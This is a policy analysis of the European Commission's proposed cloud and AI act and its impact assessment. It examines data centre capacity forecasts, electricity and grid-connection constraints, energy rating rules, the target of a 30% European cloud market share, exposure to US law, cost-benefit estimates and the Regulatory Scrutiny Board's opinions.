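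A few uses need a computer very close by. The European Commission's examples are real-time imaging during surgery and decisions by self-driving cars. Edge nodes, some no bigger than a fridge, can serve these uses. A policy for them would aim to build many small sites, and the need for those sites does little to justify tripling total capacity.

Most other uses work well enough when the data centre is some distance away. To show the disadvantage of regions with few data centres, officials point out that data takes about 10 to 15 milliseconds to travel from Poland to Frankfurt and back, compared with less than 5 between Frankfurt and Amsterdam. A firm in Warsaw that trades automatically might lose business because of this delay. A chatbot user there would not notice it, because the model takes far longer to write its answer.

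Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland have 65% of the EU's data centre capacity, but the European Commission accepts that providers can deliver cloud and AI services across borders, which weakens the complaint about concentration. The Commission's evidence on prices is confusing. It writes that businesses pay more in regions with many data centres, and a few paragraphs later that they pay more in regions with few. These claims could both be true for different services, but then spreading data centres more evenly would not lower prices for everyone. The strain that clusters put on local electricity grids is a better reason to spread them out.

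The Commission has a stronger reply on data centres outside the EU. Many customers want to keep their data in the Union, and a foreign government could restrict access to computers on its territory. Neither concern depends on speed, so both can apply to training too. These concerns justify having enough capacity somewhere in the EU, though the US Cloud Act would still apply to servers that American companies run there.

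Despite these differences, officials count all data centres together when they calculate the gap. They reason that most data centres need the same things, such as land, permits and power, and that colocation operators often do not know what their customers use the servers for. Counting them together is sensible for a law on permits, but it makes the gap less informative, because a 19 GW shortage of training capacity would call for a different response from a 19 GW shortage of capacity for hospitals and banks.

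### Whether demand is overestimated

Forecasts of computing demand eleven years ahead are unreliable, and there are specific reasons to think this one is too high. It relies on companies raising their IT budgets every year. When officials wrote the assessment, the figure they had was that only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI, so much of the expected demand comes from firms that had not yet started using it. Better chips and smaller models could also do the same work with less power.

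The Commission's main answer is that the consultants found a gap in every scenario, even with low growth. But each scenario paired weak demand with weak construction or strong demand with strong construction, and each had demand growing faster than capacity. The consultants did not test weak demand with construction going ahead as expected. Their low estimate of demand in 2036 is 43 GW and their central estimate of capacity is 42.5 GW, so in that case the gap would almost disappear without any new policy.

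Officials could fairly object that developers build less when they expect fewer customers. But developers commit to projects years in advance, so some data centres would open after demand had slowed.

The forecast could also be too low, because the consultants made it in 2025 and AI has advanced quickly since then. If demand follows the high scenario, the preferred measures would leave a gap of 23 GW in 2036. In the central scenario, they would nearly close the gap, with capacity of 60 GW against demand of 61.5 GW. The policy's apparent success therefore depends more on demand, which the Commission barely controls, than on how well governments apply the law.

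Other forecasts partly support the Commission's figures. Officials cite estimates of about 35 GW for European demand in 2030, close to the 37 GW in the consultants' central scenario. But such estimates usually include the UK, and if these do, the consultants' figure is noticeably higher than the estimates imply for the EU alone. The growth rates match more closely, with demand in the central scenario rising by about 19% a year until 2030 and published forecasts for the world ranging from 19% to 22%.

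Uncertainty about demand is a better argument against large subsidies than against faster permitting. If the EU speeds up permitting and demand falls short, investors will simply apply for fewer permits. Subsidies and grid connections for data centres that stand half empty would waste money and power that other industries could have used.

### How Article 15 would track the gap

The impact assessment describes how the monitoring under Article 15 would work. The Commission would set the method and collect the data, mostly from public sources and from reports that operators already file under EU energy-efficiency rules. National authorities would check the figures for their own countries. The results would go into the annual report on the Digital Decade, with separate figures for each member state, so readers could see whether regions with few data centres were catching up.

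The impact assessment also links the monitoring to an EU-wide capacity target for 2035, which member states would have to reach together. A collective target is hard to enforce because no single government is responsible for missing it. It would mainly put pressure on governments and give investors an idea of what the EU expects.

The European Commission estimates that all this would cost about €2.3 million over ten years. Operators would spend around one day a year supplying extra information, and each national authority would spend about 15 days checking it. The EU would get a consistent record of how much capacity exists and where, which it lacks today. With a few years of such data, analysts could test the consultants' forecast.

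Demand would remain harder to measure, because no one can count the servers that companies would have rented if more had been available. The Commission would need to track prices, vacant data-centre space and waiting times alongside its model. It would also learn more if operators reported how many calculations their machines can perform, which officials mention as an alternative to measuring capacity in megawatts. Recording who owns each new data centre would show whether European companies were sharing in the growth.

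## The energy argument: electricity, grid connections and efficiency

The consultants' high scenario, in which Europe builds far more data centres, depends on heavy investment in electricity grids. FW.MEDIA concluded that access to electricity is becoming as important to competitiveness as access to talent or capital.

The argument is strongest for training large AI models. Distance from users matters little for training, so developers have little reason to wait years for a grid connection near Frankfurt if another region offers one sooner.

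Both the price of electricity and the wait for a grid connection can influence where developers build data centres. Their behaviour suggests that the wait matters more. According to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study of 17 markets, developers facing grid delays have planned their own gas-fired power plants because opening early is so lucrative.

### How much electricity data centres use

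Data centres' consumption depends on how much of their capacity they use over time. If the EU's 12 GW ran at full load all year, the calculation would be:

12 GW × 8,760 hours = 105,120 gigawatt-hours, or about 105 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Actual consumption is probably lower. The European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026) puts data centres' share of EU electricity use at around 2.5%. The EU uses roughly 2,700 TWh a year, so that share would be about 68 TWh, which implies an average load of 64% of capacity. That is plausible, because operators keep capacity in reserve for busy periods and breakdowns, and a new building can take years to fill.

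The estimate is rough. The true load is higher if the 2.5% dates from a year with fewer data centres, and lower if that figure includes companies' own server rooms, which the 12 GW leaves out. The impact assessment's starting figure for the EU, 105 TWh, would be 3.9% of the total. It is so close to the full-load calculation that officials may have assumed data centres always run at capacity.

The same arithmetic gives a range for 2030, when the Commission expects about 28 GW.

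| Capacity | Average load | Consumption per year | Share of current EU electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GW | 64% | 68 TWh | 2.5% |
| 12 GW | 100% | 105 TWh | 3.9% |
| 28 GW | 64% | 158 TWh | 5.8% |
| 28 GW | 100% | 245 TWh | 9.1% |

At an unchanged load, data centres would therefore need another 90 TWh a year. But they could use "over 3%" of the EU's electricity by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). If the share were only slightly above 3%, the 28 GW would have to run at about a third of capacity on average, so either the 3% is too low or much of the new capacity will stand idle.

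Data centres' share of electricity use is much higher in some parts of the EU than the EU average. In Ireland, they already use more than a fifth of metered electricity, according to the country's statistics office.

### The energy roadmap

The European Commission finds that data centre electricity demand is concentrated around Dublin, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Paris, with further hotspots in Spain, Italy, Belgium, Poland and the Nordic region. Individual data centres now request as much power as major industrial plants. Officials warn that unmanaged growth could congest grids, raise electricity prices and make supply less secure, especially because data centre companies can compete strongly with other users for energy.

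Most of the roadmap's remedies depend on national regulators and grid operators. The Commission wants them to plan early with data centre developers, so that lines can be built before demand arrives. It also wants network charges to reflect the costs of each group of users, and recommends flexible connection agreements, under which a customer accepts limits on its power use at certain times. An online map called Capacitypedia should help developers find areas where the grid has spare capacity. Where it has none, the Commission accepts that some data centres may need to generate electricity on site.

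The main new instrument is a model "tripartite agreement" between data centre operators, energy companies and public authorities, which regions could adapt to local conditions. An operator might promise to share its plans with the grid company, pay for additional clean generation, reduce its demand at peak times and supply waste heat. The model could also include a "use it or lose it" rule for grid capacity that a developer has reserved. When the Commission launched the roadmap, 14 associations signed a declaration of intent and six companies signed a declaration of support (Jones, 2026, *Europe’s energy sector digitalisation and AI roadmap out*).

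The Commission promised to publish the model agreement in the second half of 2026. On 26 November, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) covered a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up data centre construction, which is probably this model. The agreements would be voluntary, as the legal publisher Conventus Law points out, so data centre operators would have to gain something from signing. The obvious reward would be a faster grid connection, but EU law requires grid operators not to discriminate between customers, which limits how far they could favour companies that sign.

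If voluntary cooperation is not enough, the Commission will consider proposing a law on how data centres fit into the energy system. The roadmap also announces legislation on electricity bills, which would clarify the principles for network charges and speed up the installation of smart meters.

The rest of the roadmap covers digital technology in the energy system. The Commission wants European companies to develop AI models that forecast demand, detect faults and help plan grids, with the first running by the end of 2027. It has set aside about €75 million for AI in energy in 2026 and 2027, and another €190 million for other digital tools. It also plans common rules for sharing energy data across borders, partly so that developers can train such models.

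Better software could ease the shortage of grid capacity. The Commission cites an estimate that new grid technologies can increase a network's capacity by up to 40%. The estimate comes from CurrENT, an association of companies that sell these technologies, and it is a maximum, so most networks would gain less.

### Waiting for a grid connection

Ember, an energy think tank, estimated in *Grids for data centres* (2025) that developers waited seven to ten years on average for a grid connection in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, and that some waited up to 13. London is outside the EU and has the same problem, so EU law is unlikely to be the main cause.

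A developer who applied for a grid connection in December 2026 and waited seven to ten years would open a data centre between late 2033 and late 2036. The Commission wants to triple capacity by 2033. Unless the waits shorten, the extra capacity in these cities must come from projects already in the queue, and developers will have to build the rest elsewhere.

The European Commission sees slow grid construction as a main reason for the queues for grid connections. A developer can build a data centre in two or three years, while a new high-voltage line often takes a decade. Many grid operators make the problem worse by handling applications in the order they arrive.

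Suppose a substation has 200 MW to spare. In 2024 a company with no land or customers reserves 150 MW, hoping to sell the project later. In 2026 another developer, with permits, finance and a tenant, asks for 100 MW. The grid operator can offer only 50 MW, although the other 150 MW may stay unused for years. Developers can also apply in several places for the same project, which makes it hard for grid operators to judge how much capacity to build.

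The European Grids Package, which the Commission presented in December 2025, would let governments organise the queue differently. According to the memorandum to CADA, they could consider a project's readiness and whether it would use the grid in a helpful way. In the example, the second developer would get its 100 MW at once. The package also proposes faster permits for new power lines and digital alternatives to building them. The Commission presents CADA as a complement that would steer data centres towards places with grid capacity and give grid operators earlier notice of them.

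Reordering the connection queue does not add grid capacity. It helps only to the extent that speculative projects are blocking real ones, and it may favour large companies, which can buy land and get permits before they have a connection. The EU would still need new lines, and the European Commission puts its grid investment needs for 2024 to 2040 at more than €1.2 trillion.

There is little evidence yet on which rules work best. BloombergNEF found minimal evidence that strict readiness requirements lead to faster connections, and judged most of the policies too new to assess. The evidence is stronger for making applicants put money at risk. When the American utility Ohio Power introduced a special tariff for large customers, its project pipeline fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. The drop shows that many applicants were not committed, but it does not show whether the remaining ones got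 power sooner.

European countries are already trying different approaches to grid connections. German grid operators give more weight to a project's maturity and technical readiness, while Spain ranks applications by sustainability criteria. Ireland's rules are likely to encourage investment in gas-fired generation, but they also require developers to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. Choosing between these rules is partly political, because a project that is ready to build may not be the cleanest one.

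### Electricity prices

Mario Draghi wrote in his 2024 report that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for electricity as companies in the United States, and four to five times as much for natural gas. The European Commission wrote in June 2026 that conflict in the Middle East had since caused further price spikes.

The effect of higher electricity prices on a data centre depends on what it is used for. A 100 MW site running at 64% load uses about 561,000 megawatt-hours a year, so each extra €10 per megawatt-hour adds €5.6 million to its annual costs, and a price gap of €50 would add €28 million. That is a serious disadvantage for an operator that rents out space and competes on price. It matters less for an AI developer, whose chips in a site of that size cost billions of euros and lose value within a few years whether or not they are running.

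American grids also have long connection queues, but a developer there who cannot get a connection can generate power on site with cheap gas. Doing the same in Europe costs much more, so slow connections are harder for European developers to get around.

### France's advantage

France has a large surplus of low-carbon electricity. Nuclear plants generate about two-thirds of its power, and according to the grid operator RTE, it exported around 90 TWh more than it imported in each of 2024 and 2025. Each year's surplus roughly equals the additional consumption calculated above for all the EU's data centres by 2030.

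France could not redirect all of its surplus electricity to data centres without consequences elsewhere. Neighbouring countries already import it, and some would burn more gas or coal if French data centres used it instead. Emissions would fall in the data centre industry's accounts, but by much less in Europe as a whole. The surplus is also an annual total, and France has much less to spare on cold winter evenings, when many homes use electric heating.

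Plentiful generation does not guarantee a quick connection either, since Paris is one of the EU's congested hubs. France has a better opportunity at old industrial sites that already have strong grid links. EDF, the state-owned electricity company, has offered some of its own land to data centre developers. BloombergNEF notes that EDF considers price in its tender, unlike the authorities and grid operators that run competitive processes in Germany, Spain and Singapore. EDF can therefore earn money from a scarce connection that a grid operator elsewhere would allocate by rules.

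### Climate goals and other users

The EU's climate policy depends on replacing fossil fuels with electricity. According to FW.MEDIA, electric cars, heat pumps and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, already compete for scarce grid connections in several regions. An electric car uses roughly 2.5 megawatt-hours a year, so the extra 90 TWh for data centres could power about 36 million cars.

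An electric car replaces one that burns petrol, and a heat pump usually replaces a gas boiler, but most new data centres add to energy use without replacing anything. If they take grid connections that factories or charging stations need, they therefore delay the shift away from fossil fuels. The main counterargument is that data centres can pay for new wind and solar farms through long-term contracts and share the fixed costs of the grid. This helps other customers only if the contracts fund generation that would not otherwise be built and network charges cover the cost of the new lines.

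On-site gas plants are a more direct threat to climate goals. BloombergNEF found that they produce more emissions than grid electricity in the markets where developers are building them. Many are supposed to be temporary, but once an owner has paid for a plant, it may be cheaper to keep running it. Most of the planned plants are in the United States, where they would add emissions equal to 10% of the power sector's 2025 total. BloombergNEF therefore considers faster grid connections the more sustainable option in developed markets. A rule that delayed grid connections for European data centres to protect the climate could increase emissions if the data centres turned to gas.

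#### Shifting demand

Data centres can reduce the conflict by using less power when the grid is under strain. Under a flexible connection agreement, a site could open before the grid operator has reinforced the local network if it agrees to cut its demand during the busiest hours. It can also earn money by adjusting its consumption to help balance supply and demand.

This is easier for some kinds of computing than others. A developer can save and pause a training run, then resume it later or at another site, but a hospital's records must be available all the time. Even where a pause is technically simple, operators earn nothing from expensive chips that sit idle, so they may prefer to keep computing and draw on batteries or diesel generators. The grid benefits either way, but diesel adds to local air pollution.

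#### Supplying heat

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. The Brussels Times reported that reusing around half of the waste heat from European data centres would match the heating demand of about 4 million households. The EU has roughly 200 million households, so the contribution would be modest overall, though it could be large in a single town.

Much of this heat is too cool for older heating networks, so a heat pump must raise its temperature, which uses more electricity. The data centre must also be close to customers, and they need little heating in summer. Reusing the heat is therefore more practical in cities with existing heat networks, such as those in the Nordic countries, than at remote sites chosen for their spare grid capacity.

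### Energy ratings and green rules

Stan (2026) reported in *EU tells Big Tech* on 18 June that energy commissioner Dan Jørgensen expected companies to support clean power and recycle waste heat. A dispute over nuclear energy had delayed a sustainability label that would show how far they did so.

The Commission adopted the label's rules, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The Commission had already adopted the rules when Euronews' *What is the EU doing to regulate data centre expansion?* (2026) came out on 24 November. The first labels should appear in 2027.

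The scheme builds on a reporting duty the EU introduced in 2023 for data centres with a power demand above 500 kW, as the European Commission explains. It grades energy and water efficiency from A to G, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, and covers clean energy, waste heat and flexibility. Grading water as well as energy is useful because some cooling systems save electricity by evaporating large amounts of water.

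The energy grade uses power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.15, cooling and other overheads take 15 kilowatt-hours for every 100 that the equipment uses. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) required a PUE of 1.15 or less for an A, and 1.35 or less for a C. Officials could still change these limits before adoption.

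A site that improved its PUE from 1.35 to 1.15 would use about 15% less electricity for the same computing. That saving is worthwhile but small compared with the projected growth of more than 130% by 2030. PUE also does not measure how much useful work the servers do. If an operator installs more efficient servers and the cooling system uses as much energy as before, the PUE gets worse even though total consumption falls.

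In its statement *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), the trade association CCIA objected that the Commission had ignored practical constraints. Climate is one such constraint, because cooling a data centre takes more energy in southern Spain than in northern Sweden. The Commission says it aims to help people compare data centres within the same region, which answers part of the objection. But companies choosing between regions may still compare the letter grades directly, and a lower grade for hot places would reflect a real difference in energy use.

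Mereu (2026) makes another criticism, about the clean energy rating, in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*. A green certificate shows that a producer somewhere has supplied a certain amount of renewable electricity to the grid. An operator that buys enough certificates can present its supply as renewable even while local gas plants power its servers at night. The certificates bring renewable producers some money, but often too little to get a new wind farm built.

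The treatment of nuclear power matters most to France. Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres* described a draft in July under which nuclear and geothermal energy could count in the calculations. In October the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) listed greater use of "renewables and low carbon energy" among the scheme's aims. Low-carbon energy normally includes nuclear, so French data centres would probably benefit.

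The label alone would not force an operator with a poor grade to improve. CADA could make it more important, because the European Commission would use the ratings to identify which data centres count as sustainable. A generous method of counting clean energy could then affect which projects receive support, as well as how they look to customers.

Binding rules may follow. In the roadmap, the Commission promised only to assess by 2027 whether the EU needed minimum energy performance standards. By September it was preparing a law, with a public consultation open until 14 December and a proposal due in the second quarter of 2027. The study behind the proposal runs for 24 months from early 2026, so the proposal is due before the study ends. If Parliament and the Council then took two years to agree, they would adopt the law in 2029, after developers had designed most of the data centres due to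 open by 2030.

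## The competitiveness argument: market share, dependence and the evidence

The Commission wants more computing capacity and faster grid connections, which would help anyone who builds data centres in Europe, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also wants European companies to win more of the cloud business. It justifies both goals on grounds of competitiveness, although the first is mainly about making the economy more productive and the second about relying less on foreign suppliers.

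### Draghi's case for an EU cloud and AI act

Mario Draghi's 2024 report started from Europe's slow growth. He attributed about 70% of the gap in income per person between the EU and the United States to lower productivity in the EU. Europeans produced about 95% as much per hour of work as Americans in 1995, but less than 80% as much by the time he wrote.

Draghi thought technology explained most of this divergence. He wrote that if the technology sector were excluded, productivity would have grown about as fast in Europe as in the United States over the previous twenty years. The United States had built very large companies on the internet, while European industry stayed in older fields such as cars. He feared that AI would widen the gap.

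Draghi's proposals included an EU cloud and AI act. According to the European Commission's summary, he argued that Europe needed better access to cloud services and more computing capacity to develop and adopt AI. He also criticised the many different national rules on public purchasing, because he believed only larger companies, often from outside the EU, could afford to comply with them.

Draghi considered it too late to build European challengers to the largest American cloud providers, because the investment was too great and would draw money away from fields where European firms had better prospects. He wanted a European cloud industry that could serve customers with a special need for sovereign services and had access to the American providers' latest technology.

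The Commission wants European providers to hold 30% of the whole European cloud market by 2035, up from about 15% today, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Draghi's productivity figures support having a larger technology sector, but they do not justify that target by themselves. American technology firms also grew by selling advertising, software and chips, and cloud computing may not be where Europe has the best chance of catching up.

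### Growth and dependence

A firm that wants to become more productive should rent the best computing power it can get for its money, whoever owns the servers. But a government may choose a European supplier to reduce its dependence on foreign companies, even if that supplier charges more or offers fewer features.

The European Commission expects most of the economic benefit of new data centres to come from the businesses that use them, rather than from construction and operation. It also expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of demand for European data centres by 2028. Faster construction could therefore raise productivity while deepening dependence on these three companies.

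It would also increase imports of hardware. Each new gigawatt needs €3–4 billion of IT equipment, and officials estimate that the EU could import chips and servers worth €47–83 billion between 2025 and 2030. A European cloud company would have to buy much of the same foreign equipment, so changing the owner of a data centre removes only part of the dependence.

Officials cite estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that put a value on each goal. If Europeans adopt AI widely and European providers capture most of the value, the gain could reach €480 billion a year by 2030. It would be about €375 billion if adoption were equally wide but Europe depended on foreign providers, and only €80–100 billion if adoption were low. In these scenarios, wide adoption is worth at least €275 billion a year and European ownership adds another €105 billion. A policy that favoured European suppliers but slowed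 adoption could therefore cost more than it gained.

The risk of that depends largely on price. Boston Consulting Group found that American companies charge 10–30% more for sovereign versions of their services than for ordinary ones. When officials compared six Amazon services in January 2026, the average premium was 15%. In competitive tenders that they saw in confidence, price differences ranged from 12% more to 10% less for the same level of sovereignty. European providers told officials that sovereignty requirements should not raise their prices. These providers have an interest in saying so, but they also have fewer changes to make than an American company.

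The impact assessment is inconsistent about whether European services are generally cheaper. It cites a report that puts European providers' prices at between a tenth and a fifth of the incumbents', but later says that the hyperscalers' scale allows them to offer "cheaper and broader services". If European prices were that low across the market, many more customers would probably have switched, even with high switching costs.

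### How European providers lost market share

European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to the European Commission. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold around 70%. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

European companies' sales grew strongly, but the market grew faster, so their share fell. Since 2022 their sales have roughly kept pace with the market. The Commission is therefore trying to raise a low share rather than stop a continuing decline.

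Officials attribute the American lead partly to US government contracts. In 2013 the CIA awarded Amazon a $600 million cloud contract, and larger contracts for several American companies followed. The contracts gave them steady income and experience with strict security requirements before demand rose sharply in Europe, where providers had no comparable customer.

US cloud providers now operate on a much larger scale than European ones. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025. OVHcloud, a leading French provider, invested €361 million in its entire 2025 financial year, including €51 million for infrastructure and networks. Amazon and Microsoft each offer more than 200 cloud services, compared with about 80 at OVHcloud.

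Most customers do not need 200 cloud services, and the European Commission writes that public administrations use about twenty on average. Its officials found that three European providers already offered broadly equivalent products for storage, networking and basic computing. The main gaps were in tools for building AI and analysing data. European companies could therefore compete for much of the public sector's ordinary work, but they are weakest in the part of the market where the Commission expects demand to grow quickly. In the Commission's consultation, 48% of those who answered a question about AI computing services said that only hyperscalers could provide them, and 3% said that European providers could.

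Customers also find it hard to leave a provider. They may have to pay to move their data, rewrite software that uses the provider's own formats and retrain their staff. The Commission expects the Data Act's switching rules to take time to have their full effect.

Officials also attribute the low share to differences between national rules, which make it hard for European providers to expand abroad. About 90% of the customers of Aruba, an Italian provider, are in Italy, and OVHcloud earns 48% of its revenue in France. American companies face the same national rules, but they can spread the cost of compliance over far more sales. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the lost share is due to the rules and how much to the Americans' head start and greater wealth. Common EU rules would help only with the share lost because of differing national rules.

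#### The 30% target

Without new policy, officials expect the European share to be between 10% and 17% in 2036, with 15% as the central case. The table behind this forecast contains an error. It shows European providers earning €564 billion between 2025 and 2036 in the central case and non-European providers earning almost €32 trillion, which would give the Europeans less than 2%. Dividing the non-European figure by ten gives 15%, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point.

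It is difficult to see how the draft law would double the share. The Commission expects EU cloud revenues of about €320 billion in 2030, with the public sector accounting for 14% of demand. It assumes that a tenth of public demand would require one of the two highest assurance levels, which only providers under EU control could reach:

€320 billion × 14% × 10% = €4.5 billion

That is 1.4% of the market. An extra 15 percentage points would be worth €48 billion, more than ten times as much. The rest would have to come from customers who are free to choose American services. Officials hope that winning sensitive government work will improve European providers' reputation with these customers. Amazon's CIA contract suggests this can happen, but Amazon was then a leader in a young market, while European providers would be challenging established companies.

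The Commission also defines the goal in two ways. In the main report, it aims to reduce reliance on "non-European" services, but in the executive summary it refers to "non-sovereign" ones. American companies can reach the two lower assurance levels, so under the second definition Europe could make progress without European providers gaining any market share.

### Foreign law and the risk of a cut-off

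The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities obtain data stored in Europe in criminal cases, though they need a warrant for the content of communications. Separately, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government compel American communications providers to help gather intelligence on foreigners outside the United States. The European Commission points out that neither law requires a European court's approval.

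A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French authorisation. This is good evidence that the legal exposure exists, but it does not show how often American authorities use their legal powers to obtain European customers' data, which matters when deciding how much to pay for protection.

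Choosing a European company does not always remove exposure to US law. US jurisdiction can also cover foreign companies with a sufficient presence in the United States, and some European providers run American software. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, offers Microsoft software to public administrations. The interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg, a German state, does not consider Delos fully sovereign and warned that the CLOUD Act could still apply to the software and the data it processes.

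A foreign government could also make a provider stop serving a customer. The loss of the International Criminal Court prosecutor's email account affected one official, but a much larger system could lose service in the same way. The Dutch identity system that Solvinity helps to run serves 16.5 million people, who use it to deal with the tax authority and other departments. The Dutch government could block Solvinity's sale to the American firm Kyndryl, but it would have had fewer options if an American company had already owned the system and Washington had ordered a cut-off.

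Such an event may be unlikely, but it could do great damage, so paying to avoid it is a form of insurance. Market share is a poor measure of how well protected Europe is. A hospital's patient records and a shop's website may bring a cloud provider the same revenue, but losing the records would be far more serious than losing the website. The Commission's separate objective of running all highly critical public-sector uses on sovereign services by 2035 fits this risk better.

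Some of the Commission's other examples have little to do with the supplier's nationality, since a dominant European supplier could also fail or raise its prices. Amazon's outage in October 2025 disrupted businesses around the world, and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost an estimated $5 billion. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many data centres depend on, customers reported price increases of 800–1,500%. Customers can protect themselves against these risks by using more than one provider, as the European Central Bank requires of banks.

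### Costs and benefits of the preferred option

In the impact assessment, officials compared three options for expanding data centre capacity and three for reducing dependence. To expand capacity, they preferred faster procedures run by national governments, with EU funding for research and selected projects. To reduce dependence, they chose the strongest option, which combines compulsory sovereignty rules with joint purchasing, more open-source software and help for small firms adopting cloud services and AI.

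The European Commission estimates the following benefits for 2027 to 2036, in 2025 prices and discounted at 3% a year.

| Source of benefit | Who benefits | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Joint purchasing and sharing of spare public computing capacity | Public authorities | €19–49 billion |
| Faster construction of data centres | Data centre operators | €8–27 billion |
| More use of open-source software | Public authorities | €2–12 billion |
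| Sovereignty audits that are valid in every member state | Cloud providers | €2–5 billion |
| Other savings | Authorities and small firms | €0.3–0.8 billion |

These add up to €31–94 billion. The costs in the Commission's summary table come to about €2.5–7 billion. The largest cost for businesses comes from requiring about 25,600 private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and health, to include sovereignty in their risk assessments. Officials expect this to take each company 20 to 110 working days. Even after savings from simpler procedures, businesses would have more administrative work than before.

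The summary table leaves out the cost of moving applications to a new cloud provider, which officials estimate at €3–15 billion. They mention it in a footnote and argue that authorities would eventually spend the money anyway, when their contracts expire. This argument is only partly convincing, because an authority that renews its contract with the same provider does not have to move anything. Including the full amount would raise total costs to about €5.5–22 billion. The benefits would still exceed the costs, but by less than 50% in the worst case.

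Even the €3–15 billion depends on authorities moving relatively few applications. Officials assumed authorities would move everything that needs level 4 and about half of what needs level 3. If the 6,400 public bodies in the officials' estimate moved every application that needs level 2 or above, the central estimate would be €86.3 billion, almost as much as the highest estimate of all the benefits. Officials consider this an extreme case, since nothing in the draft would force an authority to move existing applications at once.

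#### Where the savings come from

More than half of the estimated benefits come from joint purchasing and shared computing capacity. Officials assume joint contracts would grow from 2% to 20% of public spending on cloud and AI services over ten years, and the discounts from 10% to between 20% and 40%. Since joint purchasing would be voluntary, both the share of spending and the discounts depend on how many authorities take part.

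Discounts also save the buyer money at the provider's expense. European taxpayers gain if an American provider lowers its prices, but if a European provider does so, they gain only what the provider loses, and the provider has less to invest in catching up. So the more public contracts the Commission shifts to European companies, the less Europe as a whole gains from the discounts.

The savings on audits are also uncertain, because some would come from avoiding national audits that do not exist yet. Officials assume that a typical provider operates in 5 to 15 member states and would save money in each by having a single EU audit. But the European Commission names only France, Italy and Finland as examples of countries that already have relevant schemes, although more countries might introduce them if the EU did nothing.

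The compulsory sovereignty rules are also harder to judge because officials put them in the same option as joint purchasing. This preferred option would save public authorities €21–61 billion and the voluntary alternative €8–17 billion, but much of the difference comes from joint purchasing, which does not require compulsory risk assessments. On their own, the compulsory rules would save €2–5 billion, almost all of it on audits. They would cost providers and private companies about €0.7–3 billion, and moving applications would add €3–15 billion. Whether the rules save more than they cost therefore depends on whether one counts the cost of moving.

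The case for making them compulsory rests mainly on resilience, to which officials did not assign a monetary value. That is reasonable, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability that Washington will order a cut-off. But the large net benefit of the whole package is therefore not evidence for this part of it.

It is also unclear whether public authorities want the compulsory version. The European Commission writes in the executive summary that public bodies support the preferred option, but officials write in the main report that national authorities appeared to favour the voluntary one. They caution that few authorities answered the survey.

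### Three opinions from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the impact assessment twice before accepting it (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2026). The Board examines the quality of the evidence and leaves the political decision to the commissioners.

Officials submitted their first draft on 10 December 2025, and the Board gave a negative opinion after meeting on 14 January 2026. It found that they had not established the root causes of European companies being uncompetitive or clearly defined what counted as a sovereign service. It called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible" and told officials to count only benefits they could link to a specific measure and support with evidence. The Board also wanted a better justification for the market-share target.

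In response, officials added a history of the cloud market and described the measures in more detail. But the European Commission acknowledges that most of the assumptions in the economic model stayed the same. Officials defended them by citing interviews, surveys and a workshop whose participants confirmed all but a couple of them. Agreement at a workshop is weak support for a ten-year forecast, especially when some participants work in the industry the policy would help.

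The Board also rejected the second draft, which officials had submitted on 25 February. It wrote that the benefits "appear to be over-estimated" and that the analysis did not include all the costs of changing providers. It also objected that the results seemed to depend on assumptions that officials admitted were arbitrary, such as the market share European companies would gain and the extra cost of sovereign services. A second opinion is normally final, and the department in charge needed political guidance on whether it could continue.

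#### What changed in the third draft

Officials changed the policy as well as the analysis. The earlier version had a single sovereignty standard, with exemptions for particular cases. The new one introduced the four assurance levels and the national risk assessments. Officials counted 59 providers headquartered outside the EU that could qualify for level 1 or 2, and 226 European providers that could also reach level 3. Few European providers could yet reach level 4. According to the Commission, non-European companies could still serve 90% of the public sector's needs.

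They also stopped putting a monetary value on the wider economic gains from a larger European market share and described them in words instead. They looked for evidence on the price of sovereign services and calculated the cost of moving applications of different sizes, which might be €20,000–50,000 for a small one and €500,000 for a large one. These changes answered some of the Board's strongest criticisms and made the policy less demanding, but the target of a 30% market share remained.

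In its positive opinion of 8 May, the Board still asked for a summary table showing the cost of moving applications. Officials replied that they had changed the table comparing the options, but the table still lists public authorities' costs as €100 million to €5 billion, while another part of the same document estimates them at €4–18 billion.

The Board also asked how officials knew what share of public services would need each assurance level. They had assumed that level 1 would be enough for 70% of services and level 2 for another 20%, while 9% would need level 3 and only 1% would need level 4. The European Commission reports that it added a clarifying sentence, a modest answer given that the shares affect both the cost of moving applications and the size of the market for European providers.

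Officials redesigned one measure in response to another question from the Board, which had already approved the draft. Under the original measure, public buyers would have given extra points to bids that used technology from outside "countries of dependencies", and the Board asked why the criterion was not simply technology from within the EU. Officials replaced it with criteria for value added in the EU. They left the estimated costs and benefits unchanged, saying that these consist mostly of administrative work. In their reply, they describe the new criteria as voluntary, but the criteria are still marked as mandatory in the list of preferred measures.

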